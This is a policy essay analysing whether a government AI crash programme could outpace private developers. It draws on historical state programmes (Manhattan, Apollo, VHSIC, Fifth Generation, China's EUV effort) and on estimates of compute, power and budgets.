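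Universities and government laboratories also contributed. A team from the Air Force and MIT trained an agent that flew the X-62A within six months. The state also provides the aircraft, test ranges, pilots and secret data. It owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common design that lets one company's software run on another's aircraft. Shield AI (2026) reports that its Hivemind software already flies on a drone built by Anduril. If the Air Force falls out with a software supplier, it can keep the aircraft and replace the software, which should be easier than removing Claude was.

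A country can therefore lead at a military task even if its government wrote none of the software. But a state that wanted a secret general model better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's couldn't buy one on the open market.

### Two discoveries that stayed secret

The strongest precedents for a secret state lead come from cryptography. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was not necessary in principle. Three years later his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method.

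Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In Cocks's method, the receiver can publish the product so that anyone can encrypt a message with it, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt the message. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ had been about four years ahead but didn't reveal this until 1997.

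The second secret, a way of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer before outsiders found it. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Differences in the output that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990. They were surprised by how well the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted it. Their best attack on the full cipher needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

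Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the reason in 1994. IBM's team had learned of the technique by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, also knew of it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the agency, and the technique stayed secret for about 16 years.

A few mathematicians could make discoveries like these with pencil and paper, without a large budget or a new building. The results fitted into a few pages, and everyone who knew about them could be sworn to secrecy. GCHQ also gained little from its head start, because the method ran slowly on the computers of the time, and the academics' version, not GCHQ's, spread around the world.

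### What a frontier training run can't hide

Training a frontier model would be hard to keep secret because it takes a huge data centre, not just a few mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need $32 billion, enough electricity for the population of Seattle (on the order of a gigawatt), and more land than 450 football pitches. Thousands of workers build such a site, local officials issue permits, and utilities supply the power. A secret order for hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would also delay other buyers' orders, and they would ask why.

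Outsiders find large AI data centres. Epoch AI does so using satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because company publications alone aren't reliable enough.

But public maps are far from complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in its database held only about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Many sites below 100 megawatts may escape notice, and even the users of known sites are sometimes secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

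A government could therefore spread a gigawatt over more than ten small sites, though training one model across them would be harder because data moves more slowly between buildings than within one. It could also build openly on a military base and lie about the purpose. Satellite photographs can show the cooling equipment but not how good the model inside is. The government could hide what it was training much more easily than the fact that it had a huge amount of computing power.

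### What a state could still keep secret

Making a secret version of a company's model wouldn't require a giant new data centre, because training an existing model further on classified material usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power. Claude Gov was already a version of Claude that the public couldn't use. A version trained on decades of intercepted messages might be much better than any public model at an intelligence analyst's work without being better at anything else.

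A secret algorithm is the closest parallel to Cocks's discovery. If a government team found a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power, a run that needed a gigawatt would need only 100 megawatts, about the size at which public maps of data centres become incomplete. The team would still have to test the idea on large models, and most of the people likely to find such a method work for companies. A company can agree to keep a discovery secret for the state, as IBM did, but that would be harder now because AI researchers change employers so often.

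A government might also get a model before the public does. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months in 2026, and a government with access to such a model could hold a lead over its rivals during that time. But the developer would have the same model and would know about the lead.

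## What earlier state-led programmes achieved

GCHQ got ahead of the universities with a few mathematicians. The Manhattan Project needed whole towns and some of the largest factories ever built, and it gave the United States a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years. Supporters of a crash programme for AI hope to repeat that success, but the Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals. Governments that later ran large computing programmes, in a field where companies were already active, did much less well.

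### What the Manhattan Project started with

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, physicists already knew why a bomb should work. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If two of those each split another nucleus, the number of splittings doubles at every step. After 80 doublings, about a kilogram of uranium would have split in roughly a millionth of a second, with the force of nearly 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Physicists could calculate this before a gram of bomb fuel existed.

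Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's ability to predict text, but they can't calculate how good its predictions must become before the model can do a scientist's job.

The goal was also easy to test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes it as the clear and singular goal of building a nuclear bomb. The Army showed that it had met this goal when it detonated one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. If a state laboratory announced that it had built AGI, experts would probably argue for years about whether it had.

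### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, it accounted for 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending.

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to two production sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, took only about 4%. Nobody knew in 1942 whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so the Army built plants for both. At Oak Ridge it tried three ways of enriching uranium at once.

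About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in 1944, and several times that number worked on it at some point during the war. Most were construction workers and plant operators, and only a few thousand were scientists. Industrial companies ran the plants. DuPont built and operated Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, operated plants at Oak Ridge.

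The Army's contribution to the Manhattan Project was largely organisation. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by an Army general and a think-tank researcher, describes how the Corps of Engineers bought the land, signed the industrial contracts, supplied power, water and roads, and set up the three main sites in under two years. The writers want the Army to do similar work for AI data centres. They concede that AI depends more on a large network of firms than on secluded scientists, so the Army would be helping companies that already know how to build data centres.

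Much of the cost of frontier AI is in buildings and machines, as it was for the atomic bomb. A government that is good at construction could therefore help, but it would gain less by doing so than the US government did in 1942, because companies are already building at that scale.

### What the war supplied

The Manhattan Project needed government powers as well as money to build the bomb by 1945. Steel, copper and skilled labour were short everywhere, and the project could claim them ahead of other war work. Berg and Ho note that it had an AAA priority rating, which forced suppliers to put its orders first. When the Army couldn't get enough copper for the electromagnets at Oak Ridge, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury and wound the coils from that. It also ordered families off the land it wanted, sometimes with a few weeks' notice.

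The war also limited congressional oversight. The final bill was roughly 15 times the first estimate, which was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while remaining "completely in the dark". By contrast, the Pentagon's request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure is in a public budget document, and Congress can refuse it.

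People also accepted terms they would have turned down in peacetime. DuPont took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. The Army could assign drafted engineers to Los Alamos, and physicists who had fled Europe had strong personal reasons to want a bomb before Germany had one. A modern government could copy some of this by law, but it can't legislate the same sense of emergency.

### No company was selling bombs

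In 1942 no private firm was trying to build an atomic bomb, and the government was the only possible customer. It also controlled the fuel, because nobody else had the ore, enrichment plants and reactors to make it.

Control of the materials mattered more than the secrecy of the physics. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, an Army captain points out that fission has been textbook knowledge for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because the rest lack the materials. He thinks AI is different because chips are sold commercially around the world and ideas spread within weeks through papers and open-weight models, which he estimates are only three months behind the best closed ones.

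He is probably right about ideas, but he overstates his case when it comes to chips. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and they all depend on machines made by a single company. China has spent years trying to copy those machines, which suggests that at least one of the materials AI needs is still hard to get.

Donald Trump's White House has likened its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze objects that the Manhattan Project's leading figures were scientists, soldiers and officials, while today's are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. The wartime project also began an era of state-funded research, and AI developed after most research money had moved to companies.

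### Apollo, and a programme that cost more than either

The Apollo programme shows that a state can manage something similar without a war, though rivalry with the Soviet Union made the work urgent. It ran from 1960 to 1973, cost $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 prices) and landed astronauts on the moon six times. Like the Manhattan Project, it had a goal that anyone could see had been met, a government as its only customer and no company competing to reach the goal first.

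The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak cost at 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Berg and Ho use 0.8%, which is their figure for all of NASA, so an AI programme on Apollo's scale would cost about half of what they assume. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in the peak year, which would put all of NASA nearer 0.6%, so the two sources probably count NASA's spending differently.

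Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI because it was less narrow and drew on the whole of society. That may be good advice about how to organise a programme, but it doesn't address competition from companies, because Apollo had no commercial rival either.

The United States has also spent more on energy research than on the Manhattan Project, though most people rate the energy programmes as less successful than the bomb or the moon landings. Between the oil crisis of 1973 and 2008, the government spent $118 billion in 2008 prices on research into new energy technology, over five times the cost of the bomb. The money was spread over 35 years and several conflicting goals, such as cheap energy and clean energy. Success also depended on private buyers wanting the results. The Synthetic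 Fuels Corporation, which backed large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

### The Pentagon's fast chips

Computing is a closer comparison, because there the state had to deal with companies that were selling similar products to everyone else.

At first the Pentagon led the chip companies. Private firms invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, but from 1958 to 1964 the Pentagon paid for much of the early development and bought the early output. It used the new chips in the guidance computer of the Minuteman missile. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices' *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992) calls the Pentagon the driving force of those years. The group advised the Pentagon, so it had some reason to flatter the department, but its chairman, Jack Kilby, was one of the chip's inventors and would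 have known what role the Pentagon played. The integrated circuit market was worth only $40 million in 1964, small enough for one government customer to shape.

Then companies began putting chips into ordinary computers, telephone systems and consumer goods. By about 1980 the military's share of the chip market had shrunk to 7%. Its newest equipment used chips at least ten years behind those on sale to the public, and the gap was still growing.

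The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which ran from March 1980 to September 1990 and cost about $918 million. The Pentagon wanted to give weapon designers chips at least as good as the best commercial ones. Officials set targets for shrinking the smallest features on a chip, first to 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and then to 0.5, and for raising the clock speed from 25 to 100 megahertz. Smaller features let engineers fit more transistors into the same space.

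Nine companies drew up plans, six won contracts for the first generation, and Honeywell, IBM and TRW went on to the second. The first chip with 1.25-micron features appeared in February 1983. In December 1989 TRW demonstrated a "superchip" with more than four million transistors, over half of them spares that could take over if others failed.

The VHSIC programme worked, by its own account. The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) reports that contractors had prototypes ready before companies were due to produce equivalent commercial chips. The chips for one airborne computer cost $650,000 to develop, against $2.55 million for the previous version. The programme also produced VHDL, which commercial designers adopted too. VHDL is a language for describing a chip's structure and behaviour so that software can simulate the chip before it is manufactured.

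Leonard Weisberg, who had started the programme as a Pentagon official, estimated that it brought advanced chips to military designers three to five years sooner. By then he was a vice president at Honeywell, one of the main contractors, so his estimate is hardly neutral. He also reported that the contractors had invested at least twice as much as the government. Honeywell alone invested about $300 million. Industry's own money therefore paid for much of what the programme achieved, though the government contracts may have prompted that spending.

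Congress's auditing agency, GAO (1985), was less impressed. It found that contractors had run into significant delays with the first generation of chips and that costs had risen because the Pentagon kept widening the programme. It recommended withholding $62.2 million in planned subsidies for putting the chips into weapons. According to GAO, the Pentagon disagreed and Congress increased funding instead.

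### Why better chips didn't give the Pentagon a lead

Weapons take much longer to develop than chips do. The F-16's new radar processor, one of the VHSIC programme's early successes, was due to enter production in 1991, eight years after the first VHSIC chip. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices estimated that a technology usually took 10 to 15 years to go from demonstration to use in the field. A new generation of memory chips came out every three years, so a weapon's chips could be four generations behind when it entered service.

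The advisory group credited VHSIC with speeding up the use of advanced chips in military systems. But two years after the programme ended, the group concluded that nobody could make special defence chips equal to the best commercial ones in quality, reliability, performance and cost. Chipmakers improve by producing in huge volumes and fixing the faults they find, and the Pentagon's small orders gave them few chances to do that. The group wanted the Pentagon to buy nearly all its chips from ordinary commercial production, with a few exceptions such as the NSA's own chip plant and chips that can withstand nuclear radiation.

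The same pattern had appeared in the Gulf War of 1991. American forces used more commercial satellite-navigation receivers than military ones, and their celebrated guided weapons ran on electronics from the 1960s and 1970s.

The programme also took up virtually all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research during the 1980s, and when it ended there was hardly any other work left to continue. A crash programme for AI could likewise take money from the smaller military projects that no company will pay for, where the state has the best chance of leading.

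### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort to build intelligent machines. It cost about $1 billion and is the nearest thing to an earlier American crash programme for AI. DARPA planned to develop faster computers and better AI software together, and to demonstrate them in three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

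In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. Later versions went faster but still had trouble with things like shadows, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle before the decade ended. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never went into service. Planning software was more successful. The military used a DARPA-funded tool called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies during the build-up to the Gulf War, and officials later claimed that it had repaid decades of spending on AI research.

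Commercial products overtook much of the hardware. Specialised computers for running AI programs lost their market in the late 1980s to cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun. Thinking Machines, which had built highly parallel computers with DARPA's support, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

DARPA's self-driving vehicle failed because the computers of 1985 were far too slow and much of the software depended on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Competition doesn't explain the failure, since no company could build a good self-driving vehicle then either. In Levin and Maas's terms, DARPA was trying to sprint before there was a runway. Someone who believes that AI now has a runway can fairly object that the 1980s are weak evidence about how a crash programme would do today.

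### Japan's Fifth Generation project

DARPA acted partly out of fear of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. It spent roughly $400 million on the project. The big Japanese electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute, a mild form of the consolidation that Berg and Ho describe.

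The institute chose logic programming. A programmer gives the computer facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a mother is a parent", and the computer works out that Anna is Ben's parent. Each step is a logical inference. The project aimed to build a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second by running many processors in parallel.

Its final machines had hundreds of processors and roughly reached the lower end of that range. Hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary commercial processors had become fast enough to run the same programs and could run everything else too. In 1992 the institute gave away its software. It had trained many researchers, but it hadn't produced computers that understood language, and later progress on language came mostly from systems that learn from large amounts of data.

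The project roughly met its numerical target but did not achieve its purpose. An AI programme that defined success as a training run of a certain size could fail in the same way, because such a run is easy to verify but might be the wrong thing to build.

### China's attempt to copy a machine

China is running a crash programme to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the tiny circuits of the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has mastered this technology commercially. Each machine costs around $250 million. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales to China, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there.

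Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. It could generate the kind of light needed, but by December 2025 it hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

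The machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off the light. Extremely precise mirrors then focus the light. These mirrors are the hardest part to copy, and the Chinese team had struggled to match the ones the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

China recruited people who already had the necessary knowledge. In 2019 it began offering chip specialists abroad help to buy a home and a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. The Shenzhen team included recently retired ASML engineers born in China, who were freer to move than current employees. One of them received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the facility, he recognised former colleagues who were also working under false names. Reuters' sources thought that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these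 engineers.

Around 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from existing machines. A camera filmed each desk, and those who succeeded received bonuses. Intermediary companies bought parts second-hand and sometimes hid the buyer's identity. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated thousands of engineers across firms and research institutes. Some of its staff slept at work and couldn't go home during the week.

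This account rests mainly on a few anonymous sources, and a working light source is far from a reliable production machine. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its machines were not used to make commercial chips until 2019. If China went from prototype to commercial chips between 2025 and 2030, it would take 5 years instead of 18. That is more plausible than it sounds, because China is copying an existing machine with help from people who built it, while ASML had to find out whether such a machine was possible.

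The case supports the argument that a determined state can catch up, and it weakens the idea that scarce experts always stay with companies. But export controls helped create the conditions for it. In a free market, a Chinese chipmaker would buy from ASML, and a worse domestic machine would find few customers. The American government buys its frontier models from American companies and has no such reason to accept a worse one of its own.

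### Whether military-civil fusion put the Chinese army ahead

China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to tie the two sectors together so that the armed forces can draw on civilian research and industry. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping had encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods and help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Americans sometimes describe it as though Chinese companies were already part of the armed forces.

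In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by type.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Disclosed value, million dollars | Average value, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
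| State-owned enterprises | not the most | 242.9 | 747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 100.8 | 170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 43.4 | 161,438 |

Established arms makers still get most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other company. But firms that report no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and, as a group, won the most contracts. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital, which works on speech recognition and translation, and JOUAV, a drone maker, were among those that won the most contracts.

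Some companies outside the state sector still have ties to the state. Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the army's Rocket Force, has a founder who was a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and it took large investments from two regional governments. Still, its sale was one of the first known cases of such a company supplying a complete weapon system.

These records show the army buying AI from companies, universities and state-owned firms. An earlier CSET study of procurement, from 2021, also found that fusion was helping the army buy off-the-shelf products from private Chinese firms and from abroad. Military buyers have since paid contractors to build systems on DeepSeek's models. The army would have little reason to do that if it had a better general model of its own.

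The evidence has a serious gap because it excludes secret contracts. The Chinese military's disclosed AI contracts total only $535.5 million over two years, about 4% of what Anthropic spent on infrastructure and computing in nine months of 2026. The military surely spends far more on AI than that, and a secret frontier project would not appear in the disclosed contracts. However, it would need the same conspicuous data centres as an American project, plus chips that Chinese developers already find hard to get.

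The Modern War Institute essay argues that fusion could still put China ahead in military access to AI by getting weaker models to its officers sooner. China doesn't produce better AI, the essay says, but its institutions exist to shorten the path from a civilian product to a military one. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the Chinese army's requests for proposals and found that it was seeking AI for all domains of war, including systems to help commanders make decisions. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* adds that many of the requests set short deadlines, which allow quick and fairly cheap trials.

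Procurement requests and contracts show what an army wants and whom it paid, but not how many months passed before soldiers could use the product or whether it worked. The claim that China fields AI faster than the United States is therefore plausible but for now unproven.

### How AI compares

The cases differ in whether the state had a defined goal, whether a private competitor existed, and whether the state controlled something scarce that everyone needed.

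| Programme | Defined goal? | Private competitor? | State controlled a scarce input? | Did it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | yes | no | yes, bomb fuel | yes |
| Apollo | yes | no | largely, launch sites and big rockets | yes |
| VHSIC | yes | yes | no | met many technical targets, no lasting lead |
| Strategic Computing | partly | yes, in hardware | no | mostly no |
| Fifth Generation | speed yes, use no | yes | no | came near its speed target, found few users |
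| China's EUV machine | yes | yes, but barred from selling to China | no, foreign firms hold the best optics | no working chips by December 2025 |
| AI crash programme | partly | yes, several | not at present | – |

AI's goal is marked "partly" in the table because a government can specify a training run but not, so far, a test for AGI that most experts would accept. AI scores worse on competition than any programme in the table because the leading developers already spend more than most states could. Companies have both of the scarce inputs, advanced chips and experienced researchers, though a government could use the law to claim the chips.

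Six cases are too few to support a statistical inference, and these six are famous cases, not a random sample. The two clear successes also have the same answers in all three columns, so we can't tell from them which condition mattered most. VHSIC is the most informative case for a government considering its own AI laboratory alongside the companies, because it had a clear goal, good contractors and nearly a billion dollars, and the commercial market still outpaced it. A government that absorbed the companies would be in a different position, because it would employ its former domestic competitors and control their chips. None of the three computing programmes tried to do that.

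## What money, chips and power a crash programme would need

To lead in general models, a state project would have to train a better one than any company has. A model's ability depends mostly on how much computing goes into its training and how well the developer uses that computing. As a rough rule, the state leads if

*C*ₛ × *E*ₛ > *C*ₚ × *E*ₚ.

*C* is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. *E* is algorithmic efficiency, how much ability the developer gets out of each operation. The letter s stands for the state project and p for the largest private one.

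The state can buy new chips or take them from a competitor. Taking them shifts the balance more, because it also reduces the competitor's supply. Suppose the state has one million chips and the largest company has two million. Buying another million would bring the state level with the company, while taking a million from the company would leave the state with twice as many as the company.

Efficiency matters as much as chips in this rule. A laboratory with three times OpenAI's compute gains nothing if it needs three times as many operations to get the same result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, many of them Chinese, can make up the difference through efficiency. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. But testing a new method takes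 a lot of compute, which favours the leaders, and the leaders can copy other developers' methods too. Training on a better model's output helps most and might reduce the compute needed several-fold, though a leader can keep its best model private. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. A new state laboratory would have much the same options, so it couldn't count on winning with far fewer chips.

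### Epoch AI's estimate from July 2025

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed a budget on the scale of Apollo, $244 billion a year for three years.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Speed bought in the first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
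| Speed bought over three years | chips get 30% better value each year, so 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Less precise arithmetic | 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit, twice as fast | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | chips reach 40% of their top speed | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The speed-per-dollar figure is for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

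Berg and Ho also estimated what a project could get by pooling the chips that American companies would own anyway. They extrapolated Nvidia's sales to estimate that these companies would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The FLOP figure seems a little high, since with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, as in the budget calculation, that many H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

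The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the compute of the largest model known in mid-2025 and nearly 10,000 times that of GPT-4. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether companies could reach roughly this scale by the end of the decade. The project would reach it about two years sooner.

The estimate assumes ample money and political support. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might prompt such a project but would also cut the supply of chips. Huge government orders could also raise prices, and a project must complete smaller training runs before its largest one.

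### How much electricity it would take

Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho thought chips would run short well before electricity.

Berg and Ho's power figure looks much too low. They multiply by the 40% utilisation rate, apparently assuming that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its maximum power. But large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and a site has to be able to supply the peak. Without that multiplication, their method gives 18.5 gigawatts.

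Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has 1.475 million H100 equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts before cooling, while all 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Newer chips will do more work per watt, which should reduce the power needed somewhat.

Berg and Ho suggested expanding the site at Abilene, Texas, with power from nearby plants. The expanded site would use only about 2% of the state's generating capacity, but a 23-gigawatt site would use about 13%. A project could avoid drawing that much power in one place by spreading the training run over many sites and accepting slower links between them.

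### The same sums in late 2026

Company spending has grown so fast that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes no longer look very large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. Spending at the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year, $122 billion, would be about 17% of that total and little more than half of Amazon's $220 billion. Apollo-scale spending would be about a third of the four-company total. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, a rate that matches the Manhattan Project's peak year every seven or eight weeks.

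Spending may be even higher next year. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than the equivalent of Apollo's peak share of GDP, according to Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could together spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

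Only part of this money goes to chips. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If all four companies spent the same share of their total on such hardware, it would come to about $475 billion worldwide in 2026. That is roughly twice the yearly average that Berg and Ho projected for AI hardware in the United States.

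The chips have probably arrived early too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI found in October that new capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If they kept that share, they would have passed Berg and Ho's 27 million during 2026, a year or more ahead of schedule.

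No state project began in 2025, so three years of Apollo-scale spending could no longer end in 2027. If the spending began in January 2027, it would end in December 2029. Chips would provide more computing power per dollar by then, and the same budget would pay for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Whether that would put the programme ahead depends on how fast the companies' own training runs grow. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

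| Yearly growth of the largest private run | Its size at the end of 2029 | State run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 × 10²⁹ | less than a third as large |
| 4 times | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | somewhat smaller |
| 3 times | 0.7 × 10²⁹ | almost three times as large |

The state would have the larger run only if private growth averaged less than about 3.8 times a year, which is quite possible. The leading developers have grown partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and once they can't increase that share further, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after that would require more than doubling capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Companies have also been making their training runs longer, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier developers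 will reach that limit around 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

Cash is also getting tighter. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding compute. A government with an Apollo-scale budget would therefore be betting on a private slowdown that had not clearly begun by late 2026.

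### Taking chips instead of buying them

Consolidation changes the balance much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading American developers was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
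| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| All five | 6.13 | – |

A state that took over only OpenAI's computing would be about 10% ahead of Google DeepMind, a difference well within the margin of error. If it took over both, it would have 3.3 million H100 equivalents, 2.8 times Anthropic's 1.2 million. All five companies together have 3.5 times OpenAI's total, a little below the four to five times that Berg and Ho estimated in 2025. At fivefold growth a year, a 3.5-fold increase equals about nine months of growth.

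Getting the same 2.8-to-one lead over OpenAI by buying chips would take 4.9 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one large Anthropic and Amazon site at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100 equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the purchase would cost about $244 billion, a full year of an Apollo-scale budget. The $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure would buy about 0.9 million.

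Companies would keep adding compute while the government bought its chips. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would have about 7 million H100 equivalents at the end of the year, compared with the state's 4.9 million. The state would still have more compute for research, because it could use all its chips for that, while OpenAI needs about half of its own to serve customers and would have about 3.5 million left. Money alone can therefore make a state project competitive, but a Manhattan-scale budget would buy only half as many chips and leave the state behind OpenAI in research compute.

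The five developers used less than half of the about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, so a project could pool more compute than theirs. The five big American owners had about 11 million of those in operation, six and a half times what OpenAI used. That is still less than the tenfold increase that Levin and Maas required.

Putting the chips under one owner wouldn't turn them into one machine, because they differ in design and are spread over dozens of sites. Google mostly uses chips of its own design, Amazon has its Trainium chips, and Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI rely mainly on Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt the training software to each kind. The largest site holds only about a twentieth of Berg and Ho's 27 million.

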